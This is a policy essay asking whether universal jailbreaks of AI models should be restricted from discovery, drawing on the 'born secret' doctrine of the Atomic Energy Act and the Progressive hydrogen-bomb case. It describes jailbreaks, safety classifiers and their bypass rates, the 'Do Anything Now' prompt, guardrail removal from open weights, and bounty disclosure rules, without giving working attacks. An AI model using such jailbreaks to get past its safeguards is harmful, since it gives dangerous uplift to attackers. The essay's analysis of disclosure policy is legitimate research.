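# Should Universal Jailbreaks Be Restricted Information from the Moment They Are Found?

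## Universal jailbreaks and what restricting them at birth would mean

A universal jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that reliably gets past an AI model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. Academic researchers, government testers and criminals all look for such inputs, and no statute in the United States makes one secret merely because somebody has found it. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about how to build a nuclear weapon secret as soon as it exists, whoever worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A rule of this type is a restriction at birth, meaning that it takes effect without an official decision about the particular item. If such a rule covered universal jailbreaks, a person who found one could not lawfully publish it until the government agreed.

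In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control order over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. It was the first use of such powers against an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The order restricted access to the model, whereas a restriction at birth would apply to the jailbreak itself.

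### How developers protect a deployed model

Some of the abilities a large language model gains in training are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which means anything that stops the model from giving dangerous help. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it brought the model back after the export order, describes several kinds. One is training the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Another is the safety classifier, a smaller, separate AI system that checks requests and answers during a conversation and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company also reviews past activity for patterns of misuse. It does not expect any of these safeguards to hold alone, so it relies on the combination.

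Classifiers provide much of the protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one guarded by the company's first generation of classifiers. Anthropic trained those classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a written list of rules. Under the rules, for instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

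A classifier can block harmless requests or allow harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error to prefer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model therefore refuses some reasonable requests, but an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was never very dangerous.

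None of this makes a model impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably out of reach. One reason, according to CNAS, is that a model learns what to refuse and what to answer from examples, and no set of examples defines that line perfectly. Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute's testing team, notes that attackers who can alter those parameters can remove the guardrails altogether. Such attackers have little need for a jailbreak, so a rule about jailbreaks would mostly affect closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's own service.

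### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that bypasses a model's safeguards. Most have limited effect. A narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few prohibited requests. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which elicit only material within the safety margin or ambiguous material just beyond it.

CNAS calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, even on unrelated subjects. Its example is the "Do Anything Now" prompt from the early days of ChatGPT, which worked on questions about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which sets the terms on which the company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, defines a universal jailbreak slightly differently, as "a generalized technique that reliably elicits policy-violating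 responses" regardless of the request.

The two definitions share a central idea but differ on two details that would matter a lot in a statute. CNAS describes a piece of text, while Anthropic describes a technique, which might produce many different texts. They also differ on how many subjects a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic's programme tests entries against a set of harmful biological questions and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer them in detail. An attack that worked on all of biology and nothing else could win the bounty, though its scope would be much narrower than that of "Do Anything Now".

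In practice, somebody has to pick a list of questions and a pass mark. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which the company did this. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers, using ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

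Davies singles out universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, unlike getting it to make one toxic remark. The person attempting the project needs a jailbreak that keeps producing accurate answers. Someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find another each time the project reaches a new question.

### Four things a rule could restrict

People who talk about keeping a jailbreak secret may mean any of four things: the jailbreak string, which is the exact text that works; the technique behind it, which a skilled reader could use to write new strings; any dangerous answers the model gives once its safeguards fail; or the mere fact that a jailbreak of a certain model exists.

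The prompt string is the easiest to identify and the easiest to use, since a reader only needs to copy it. CNAS's proposed severity scale distinguishes openly published prompts from openly published techniques. A technique takes more work to use, but it may also last longer, because a developer can block one string without blocking the method behind it. However, no clear boundary separates techniques from ordinary research on how models fail, and it is hard to say how detailed a description must be to count.

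Outputs raise a separate problem, because they can be dangerous however the reader obtained them, and some may already be illegal to pass on. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act controls from its creation, even if the model had pieced the instructions together from public sources. On that view, the law already covers the answer, with or without a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak string, by contrast, may contain no dangerous science, because the same text has to work on many requests and so need not mention pathogens or explosives. It is more like a key than a blueprint, unlike most of what nuclear secrecy protects.

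The fact that a jailbreak exists is the least dangerous information about it and has the widest audience. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) want policymakers to be told that jailbreaks exist, and users and the public too once that is safe. Both work in AI safety, Barton-Cooper at the research programme MATS and Gleave as head of the non-profit FAR.AI. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and let researchers describe their work at a high level after the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has run out. Anthropic's bounty terms are much stricter. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without the company's consent they may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". A catch-all clause covering other information about the programme appears to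 bar them from revealing even that an attack succeeded.

### The rule, stated exactly

Under the rule at issue, Congress defines a category of universal jailbreaks by statute. A jailbreak that fits the definition becomes restricted information the moment somebody discovers it, before any official has seen it. The restriction binds anyone who holds the jailbreak, including a private person with no security clearance, government funding or contract with the developer. It lasts until an official authorized by the statute lifts it for that jailbreak.

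The narrower form of the rule covers only jailbreak strings. A wider form also covers any description of a technique that would let a reader produce a working string. Neither form covers the fact that a jailbreak exists or any dangerous outputs, though other laws may apply to those outputs.

Suppose a student trying out a chatbot stumbles on a prompt that gets it to answer every forbidden question. Under this rule, the student would immediately hold restricted information, and posting the prompt online would break the law. Emailing it to the developer might also break the law unless the statute named developers among the people whom finders may tell, as any workable version would have to. The restriction would remain even after the developer blocked the prompt, and the student would still have to wait for an official release. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws,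 the finder reports the flaw privately, waits through an agreed delay called an embargo, and then publishes.

Ordinary classification could not restrict a jailbreak from the moment it is found, because information stays unclassified until an authorized official decides to mark it secret. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on how developers and governments should exchange information about upcoming models, points out that under Executive Order 13526 officials can consider classifying information about the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. A jailbreak of a powerful model might qualify. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not cover the student's prompt.

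Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret by default until the government officially declassifies it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the category as covering any information that meets the statutory definition, including academic work, even if it doesn't come from the government or government research.

### Who has proposed anything like it

No bill in Congress and no federal agency appears to have proposed restricting jailbreaks at birth. The measures under discussion in Washington in 2026 mostly target models. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of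 care and let the government block models it considers unsafe. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Its section on frontier models disclaims any authority to require licences for them, and the order does not mention jailbreaks.

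The CNAS proposal comes closest in subject matter. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to run a standing process to receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, judge their severity and "authorize public disclosure in a manner that minimizes security risk". The agencies could presumably also refuse authorisation, which would give them some control over disclosure. However, CNAS does not say that a finder who bypassed the process would break any law, and the process begins only when somebody reports a jailbreak, which may be well after its discovery.

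The closest proposal for a legal mechanism comes from Mark and Scher, who examine whether the government could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They conclude that no agency has standing authority to do so and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Their proposal concerns research that makes AI more capable, not ways around safeguards. So does a draft international treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works. *Article VIII* of the treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It site, defines "Restricted Research" by subject, such as better training methods and more efficient AI chips. *Article IX*, on the same site, would have each country set up secure means for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" in those subjects. This would in effect restrict information from the moment of discovery, but for AI capabilities research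 rather than jailbreaks.

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), an academic precursor, includes prompt-based jailbreaking strategies among the kinds of hazardous information that need careful handling, but it focuses on principles for sharing such information responsibly. Anthropic's bounty terms already impose something like indefinite secrecy by contract, but they bind only the people who sign them. A statute would also cover people who have not signed.

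### The case for the rule

Since nobody has argued for the rule in full, its case has to be put together from what people have said about jailbreaks and about nuclear secrecy. It comes to six premises:

1. A universal jailbreak unlocks serious harm.
2. Publishing it adds to that harm.
3. A legal restriction would keep it from attackers.
4. A statute can define the category.
5. The restriction costs research and defence less than the harm it avoids.
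6. The rule is lawful, and no milder measure does as well.

If all six hold, Congress should restrict universal jailbreaks from the moment they are found. The argument needs all six, but if one holds only in part, a narrower rule might still be justified. For example, if Congress could define strings clearly but not techniques, the argument would still support a rule covering only strings.

Whether a jailbreak enables serious harm depends on uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from other tools and sources. A jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry provides very little uplift, however many questions it answers. Supporters of the premise can point to signs that dangerous groups value jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives.

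One attacker can do damage with a jailbreak that never becomes public, so the argument needs a separate premise that publication adds to the damage by giving the jailbreak to people who would not otherwise have had it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not favor secrecy for its own sake, but they accept that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, since bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer patches the model.

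Even if publishing jailbreaks does harm, a law restricting them might not keep them from attackers. A criminal might ignore the law, get the string from someone abroad, or find the same flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. The restriction helps only to the extent that attackers depend on what law-abiding people publish.

At the moment of discovery, a finder would have to decide whether the jailbreak met the definition, with no official to ask. The nuclear category is defined by subject, so a physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns the design of a bomb. But whether a jailbreak is universal depends on how well it works, and on which models and questions, which the finder may not know until after a good deal of testing.

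Restriction would hinder people who study and repair safeguards. Davies's team has found attacks on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with both companies to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, so other developers have reason to want those examples quickly. Permissions in the statute could preserve some of this work. The case for restriction assumes that the work still lost would be worth less than the harm avoided.

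The last premise includes a legal claim and a comparison with other policies. A ban on publishing is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and Mark and Scher note that American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. A rule that survived in court would still have to work better than the alternatives. If an embargo of a few months kept a jailbreak out of circulation until the developer had fixed it, indefinite secrecy could be justified only by the harm publication could still do after that.

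## How nuclear information became secret from the moment it exists

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. German scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in late 1938, and within months some physicists in the United States saw that it might make a bomb possible. A group led by Leo Szilard tried to hold back results that could help Germany build one. Enrico Fermi, who joined the group, called this "voluntary censorship", according to the Department of Energy's *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996). A first attempt in 1939 failed to win wide support, but a second had succeeded by mid-1940, according to *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's study of American secrecy rules. The military said it had no interest in controlling the research.

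When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, they kept their results from Soviet readers but also revealed that there were results worth hiding. Early in 1942 a Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other well-known physicists no longer appeared in print. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to lose no time in building a bomb. By October the Soviet project had a director. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations study of secrecy rules that apply to private citizens, recounts the episode.

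In June 1942 the US Army took over the bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project. In a history appended to the House report, Richard Hewlett, a former chief historian of the Department of Energy, traces the "born classified" idea to this period. Only about twenty officials had access to information from all parts of the project. Everything about it, including its existence, was secret from the start, so nobody had to decide whether a particular calculation should be secret.

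The bombing of Hiroshima disclosed the most valuable fact, that such a weapon worked. Five days later the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* sets out the tests that each item in the report had to pass. One test depended, in effect, on how soon somebody else would find the same thing. Officials could release information relevant to making bombs only if a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

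The project's scientists doubted that secrecy could last. In November 1945 a committee led by the physical chemist Richard Tolman and including J. Robert Oppenheimer advised on what to release. It accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty years. Four senior reviewers went further in August 1946: "The facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information."

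### Congress writes the rule into law

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act largely took the scientists' side. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only technical information, within the limits of the Espionage Act. According to Hewlett, McMahon's committee moved away from this approach over the next four months. Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons".

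The committee gave up trying to separate basic science from technology. It renamed the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. Many in the House wanted even tighter control, and a motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes. The president signed the Act on August 1, 1946. Even the Senate committee expected the protection to be temporary, and its report described the secrets as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover".

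The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information explains that Congress chose a statute because a statute applies to all citizens and reaches further than an executive order. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor the only American statutes to set up a programme restricting the dissemination of information, although a separate law allows secrecy orders on inventions in patent applications.

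The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies. It let them see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules, and it made declassification easier. But it left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, even though critics had already asked Congress to reverse the rule. In 1953, for example, Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City bar association proposed that atomic information be "born free" unless it fell into specific categories set by Congress, such as weapons, or the Commission found a positive reason to withhold it.

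### How the Act works

Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", "the production of special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes anything the government has declassified or formally removed from it.

The word "concerning" makes this very broad. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, notes that "design" is defined to include research and development data, and that research and development includes "theoretical analysis". On a literal reading, a discussion in a college physics class could produce Restricted Data.

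The definition does not require the government to own the information, to have paid for it or to have given its author access to secrets. The Commission took this to mean that the Act covered everyone. In a 1964 draft regulation, it claimed authority over information from a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity".

Congress never said outright that the Atomic Energy Act covers private work. In 1947 the Attorney General found "considerable indication" that Congress had meant it to, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not act on it. Cheh finds wording in the Act that supports each reading. The Act has a procedure for releasing data about other countries' atomic programmes, so Restricted Data can originate outside the American programme. Yet the rules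 on who may have "access" make most sense if the government already holds the data and decides who may see it. A statute on jailbreaks could avoid this dispute by stating that it covers private discoveries.

Merely possessing Restricted Data is not a crime, as Department of Energy witnesses told the House subcommittee in 1980. They called advance review of private researchers' papers a particularly complex problem, and the committee concluded that the government could not require private citizens to submit their work for clearance. However, the Act did require anyone who made an invention or discovery useful in atomic energy to report it to the government or apply for a patent, which also brought it to official attention.

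The main crime is communicating the data, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who does it intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. For someone who has only "reason to believe" that the data will have either effect, the maximum penalty in 1980 was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Current and former government employees, contractors and licensees commit a separate offence if they knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, whether or not they expect harm. The maximum penalty for that offence in 1980 was a $2,500 fine.

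The second of these standards matters most for a private author, and on paper it is easy to meet. Courts have read almost identical words in the Espionage Act to cover a person who knows that a disclosure will help another country, even if it does the United States no harm. Cheh adds that officials can create the "reason to believe" themselves by warning an author that publication would be harmful. But juries might be more reluctant to convict. Representative Paul McCloskey wrote in his additional views to the House report that the Justice Department and the FBI had little hope of convicting private citizens.

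If the government judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction forbidding it. A judge granted one in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Officials have no general right to inspect manuscripts, so they can stop only the publications they hear about in advance.

**Declassification** requires an official decision. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires the Commission, whose role here has since passed to the Department of Energy, to release data that "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security" and to keep the rest under "continuous review". The 1946 Act had set a stricter test, under which the Commission could release only what would not adversely affect national defence. Quist reports that officials found this difficult to apply, because almost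 any technical paper might give an adversary some help.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. Under the executive order in force in 1980, most other classified documents became public automatically after six years, or twenty at most. The House bill that led to the 1954 Act had a clause that would have ended Restricted Data status after three years unless the government made a specific finding to renew it, but Congress dropped the clause. Department of Energy regulations now allow members of the public to ask for particular information to be released.

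### Private work under the Act

For years the Commission avoided testing its claim over private research. Hewlett explains that the Commission gave companies Restricted Data only under contracts or access agreements that bound them to its security rules. All the Restricted Data created in the 1950s therefore stayed under its control by agreement as well as by statute.

The gas centrifuge disrupted this arrangement. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope that bombs need, and it might do so cheaply in plants small enough to hide. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the technology, and some might not need government data to do it. The Commission amended its permit rules in 1961 so that they applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". As a result, a company needed an access permit even for information it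 had produced itself.

The Commission's staff then spent more than five years on a regulation that would have stated the claim openly. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. The department eventually accepted the draft, provided that the Commission removed the references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published it in 1967, the New York City bar association objected that the regulation lacked clear authority in the Act and violated the First Amendment. The staff tried narrower definitions, but colleagues complained that these left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners were still unconvinced and sent the legal questions out for further study, and the regulation never took effect.

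Later that year KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the Commission about its work on using lasers to set off small thermonuclear reactions. The work was relevant to weapon design, so a private company was once again producing information that was secret from birth. Although the Commission claimed that the statute already bound private researchers, it still preferred to have them sign contracts, and it went back to negotiating ones that involved no money but gave it a legal basis for control.

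Companies that cooperated could lose a great deal. Four were privately developing centrifuges under such arrangements when the government decided in the 1960s that this work should stop. Cheh writes that the decision was catastrophic for one of them, because centrifuges were its entire business.

The Commission also intervened in publishing. In 1950 *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Its editors believed the technical content was already well known, but they cut the passages the Commission objected to. The original copies and printing plates were then destroyed under the Commission's supervision. Bethe had been a consultant to the Commission, so this was not clearly a case of private information.

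A clearer example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP. If the paper contained Restricted Data, it was secret before any official had read it. In that case, the government's decision only notified Phillips and anyone else holding a copy of the paper's legal status.

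Similarly, in 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, wrote a paper based on a weapons document he had found in the public library at Los Alamos, and the government classified the paper. Both students showed that a capable outsider could assemble sensitive material from public sources, and classifying the result afterwards could not make those sources less available.

### What the secrecy cost

The House committee withheld judgment on Restricted Data because it was still waiting for court papers from the *Progressive* case. The criticisms in its report come from the witnesses it quotes, from McCloskey and from Cheh's article.

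Many of the complaints concern uncertainty about what was secret. Fermi told Congress in 1949 that he had wanted to give his students at the University of Chicago some background on atomic energy. He had a fair idea of what was classified, but he avoided the subject because a student might ask a question he could not answer. "Nobody knows exactly where the wall begins", he said. Fermi had helped to build the first bombs, and researchers outside the programme knew much less than he did about where the limits lay. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified in 1957 that they dared publish only what they knew to be stale.

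A rule of this kind therefore suppresses some work it does not cover. That loss is hard to measure, because it consists of lectures not given and papers not written. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, pointed to an indirect sign of it in 1957, when he noted that classified reactor technology had produced relatively few patentable ideas, although it ought to have been a "happy hunting ground" for them. He blamed this partly on secrecy and partly on the Act's unusual patent rules.

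Declassification was also slow. The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of documents from the Manhattan Project. According to Quist, about 500 had been released by the end of 1946. In 1947 some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000. This suggests that most of the documents they reviewed did not need to be secret, although people may have put forward the easy cases first.

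Cheh attributes the delay partly to incentives. An official can later correct a wrong decision to keep a document secret, but not a wrong decision to release it. All secrecy systems have this bias toward secrecy, but under the Atomic Energy Act information also stays secret if officials do nothing. In 1979 the only available list of declassified subjects was more than six years old, and the Department of Energy called it obsolete.

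McCloskey objected to the department's power. He counted nine people, six government employees and three private citizens, who had written in good faith from material they believed to be public and whose work the department then classified. At the hearings he asked whether the threat of using the law, more than the law itself, was the department's key weapon. Its deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey proposed removing lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the category, and convicting private citizens only if they specifically intended harm.

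### Whether secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb

The Department of Energy defended the born-classified concept in a June 1980 letter to the subcommittee, calling it as vital "in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism" as it had been after the Second World War. The argument has some force. A government trying to build a bomb must solve many engineering problems, and each one it has to work out for itself takes time and money. Even the scientists who doubted that basic physics could stay secret wanted to protect production figures and the details of weapons. They objected mainly to the breadth of the rule.

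It is much harder to show that the secrecy worked. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only three years after Congress passed the first Act, and Britain followed in 1952. The law did little, if anything, to delay a large state with good physicists and spies. Later the bomb spread more slowly than many people had feared. In 1980 experts in the Carter administration named nine more countries that might be able to build nuclear weapons by 1990. Only South Africa had built them by then.

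Secrecy may have helped, but there were other barriers in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up inspections of nuclear material. The House Committee on Government Operations observes that the treaty did not include controls on atomic information, in effect conceding that the know-how was already public. Foreign research also limited what American secrecy could do. Private companies in Western Europe, which the Act could not restrict, did much of the work that made the gas centrifuge attractive. The department's letter did not estimate how long the rule had delayed anybody, and the historical record does not allow a confident estimate.

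### A model's answer and the string behind it

Suppose somebody enters a universal jailbreak string into a chatbot, asks how to design a nuclear weapon and receives an accurate answer. The answer is data concerning the design of atomic weapons. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it makes no obvious difference that a machine did. In their Princeton CITP analysis, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson also think the Act may well cover such an answer.

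AI companies often warn in public that their models might one day help people build such weapons. Zhang and Henderson also think a court could treat these warnings as evidence that a company had "reason to believe" its model's output would cause injury. If so, the companies that warn most openly would face the greatest legal risk under the Act.

Their analysis covers a model's outputs and parameters but not the string, which gets a different result under the same test. A string with no nuclear content is only information about how a model behaves, which is not one of the three subjects. A prosecutor could argue that the string still "concerns" weapon design because it leads to a design, but a retired weapons scientist's home address might also lead to one, and nobody would call that address Restricted Data.

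The Act could still apply in two cases. A string that itself contained weapon details would be covered, although it would probably be a narrow jailbreak. And because the Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies, someone who sent a string to a foreign government to help it extract a bomb design might be guilty of attempting to communicate Restricted Data. That crime would depend on the sender's purpose, so anyone else could still lawfully hold or publish the string.

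A jailbreak might have more effect on the model's legal status. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model could itself be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from its parameters, but that perhaps only the outputs of a closed model would be if its filters hold such secrets back. That distinction relies on the filters working, and a universal jailbreak is evidence that they do not. Even so, the Act would restrict the model and its answers, not the jailbreak string. Congress would have to create a new category to restrict the string, defined by what a text does to a model instead of by its subject.

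### The conditions that made the system workable

Zhang and Henderson doubt that controls on information are the right tool and suggest that governments might do better to intervene further downstream. Phillips drew a similar lesson from his own bomb design. He wanted to show that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could".

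Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and making them takes large, expensive plants. The 1946 Act gave the government a monopoly over these materials as well as control of the information. Secrecy was therefore not the only barrier to building a bomb, and a leak was seldom a disaster, because anyone who obtained a secret design still had to find the material.

There were also few people who could produce new secrets. In the early years nearly all of them worked for the government or its contractors, in careers that depended on keeping their security clearances. The Commission knew who they were and could reach them through their employers. Its job became harder when private companies entered the field, and later when students and journalists began to piece designs together from material in libraries.

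Finally, the secrets kept their value for decades. In January 1979 the Department of Energy began to review 25 patent applications from the Manhattan Project, which had been in sealed packages for over thirty years. It found that all 25 still contained Restricted Data and rated 17 of them Secret. The laws of physics don't change, so a bomb design that worked in 1945 would still work in 1979, and keeping it secret for that long was not pointless. A developer can change a model in days, so a jailbreak string may not stay useful nearly as long.

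## The Progressive case

Until March 1979 the government had never gone to court under the Atomic Energy Act to stop or punish political speech, according to a brief by lawyers for *The Progressive*. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, quotes the brief in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, his November 1979 account of the case. *The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Knoll and his managing editor, Samuel Day, believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. In 1978 they asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article about that secrecy.

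Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading encyclopedias and the Congressional Record, visiting weapons plants on tours the Department of Energy arranged, and asking scientists and officials whether his diagrams were right. He arrived by elimination at an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted it to be accurate, to show that anyone who looked could find the country's most famous secret.

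DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) tell the story in detail in *Born Secret*. The four were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which worked under contract to the Department of Energy. They had reviewed a draft for the magazine and later gave evidence on its side, so they were not neutral.

### From the draft to the injunction

Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent their own copy and asked the department to check the technical details. The department received that copy on February 27, according to the trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Within days, officials told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data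 and offered to help rewrite the secret passages, which made up about a fifth of the text. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8.

Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day in Milwaukee. He said he would want to think for "a long hard time" before handing such a weapon to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. According to Knoll, Warren had not read the article.

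Both sides presented their evidence in affidavits, many of them secret. The magazine's lawyers needed security clearances to read the secret ones, and they could not tell their clients what was in them. The magazine printed excerpts from the public versions in May 1979 as *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned that publication would raise the risk of more countries getting thermonuclear weapons, but he acknowledged that he had no scientific training and was relying on other affidavits. The technical case came from people like Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist, who stated that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored Hans Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but he now supported the government. He believed Morland's article would "substantially hasten"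 the development of such weapons elsewhere.

On the other side, Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, thought that a competent physicist who had seen a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana* could reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours". Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, agreed that the basic principles could be worked out from public information, and said parts of Rosengren's affidavit were wrong. Kidder knew the real designs, so the magazine was not relying only on outsiders' guesses.

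These opinions are hard to weigh. According to one defence affidavit, people who work with classified information may struggle to judge what others could deduce without it. Anyone who has just read the answer in a draft has the same problem. DeVolpi and colleagues admit that the draft contained a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them, although they had never tried to work out how to build such a weapon.

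The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the court to appoint independent experts. Warren refused because he thought a panel would only add more opinions to both sides. On March 26 he gave the parties a few hours to agree to mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would stay in force until a full trial.

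### How the information came out anyway

The injunction stopped the magazine but not other people's research. The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, complaining that the government had revealed secrets in its own affidavits. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, defied a government order and printed it. In all, seven newspapers published the letter, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

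The government had classified Dmitri Rotow's student paper on bomb design the year before. While doing research for the ACLU, he found a 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and it contained much more sensitive material than Morland's article. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused on June 15 in an opinion that he kept secret from the defendants. He reasoned that a mistaken declassification did not put the report in the public domain.

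By the time an appeals court in Chicago heard the case on September 13, the government's position had weakened. According to Knoll, it had conceded that two of the three concepts it wanted to protect were already public, and it maintained that Morland had got the third wrong. It had also begun to argue that the First Amendment did not protect technical information at all.

Meanwhile, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first design the government classified would win. He described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. On September 15 the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it in full the next day. On September 17 the government announced it would drop both cases. The appeals court lifted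 the injunction on September 28, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue as he had written it.

### The government's argument

**Information is restricted whoever derives it.** Government lawyers conceded that some of the article might be Morland's original work, but argued that this made no difference. In their view, Congress had made nuclear information "classified at birth" so that officials could assess it before anyone disclosed it. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes their briefs and disputes their reading of the Act. James Goodale was a senior executive of the New York Times Company, which had won the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He argued that the Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing it, and that a judge in the 1971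 case had found that the same word in the Espionage Act did not cover publication. The magazine's lawyers added that the Act was unconstitutionally vague if it did cover publication. Warren rejected both arguments, holding that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine and that the Act was clear enough as applied to this article.

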